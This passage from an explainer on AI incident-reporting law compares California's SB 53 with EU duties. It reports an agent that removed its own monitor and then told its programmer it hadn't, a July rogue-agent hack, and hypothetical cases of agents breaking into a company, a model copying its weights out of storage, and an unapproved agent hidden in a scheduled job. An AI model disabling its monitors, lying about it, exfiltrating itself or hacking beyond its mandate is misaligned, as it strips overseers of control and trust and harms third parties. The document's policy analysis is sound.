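| Agents break into another company, with no injuries | Probably reportable within five days | Not reportable below $1 billion in damage, unless the deception category applies |
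| A model copies its weights out of secure storage, with no injuries | Probably reportable within five days | Not reportable unless the deception category applies |

The agent that removed its own monitor in October and then told the programmer it hadn't might fit the deception category. It is debatable whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the agent was doing routine coding work.

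California's AI safety law did not cover the July hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). California's attorney general did not need a reporting duty to act, and sued OpenAI in November over the safeguards it had lacked (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

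The state may still learn of smaller events through developers' risk summaries. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.

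The California and EU reporting duties both fall on the model's developer. If the bus company found an unapproved agent in its pipeline, neither set of duties would require the company to tell anyone, although other laws might. California lets members of the public report incidents, and the EU code asks developers to tell users how to report them. Often only the host can see the scheduled job, so the developer may never learn of it unless the host chooses to report it.
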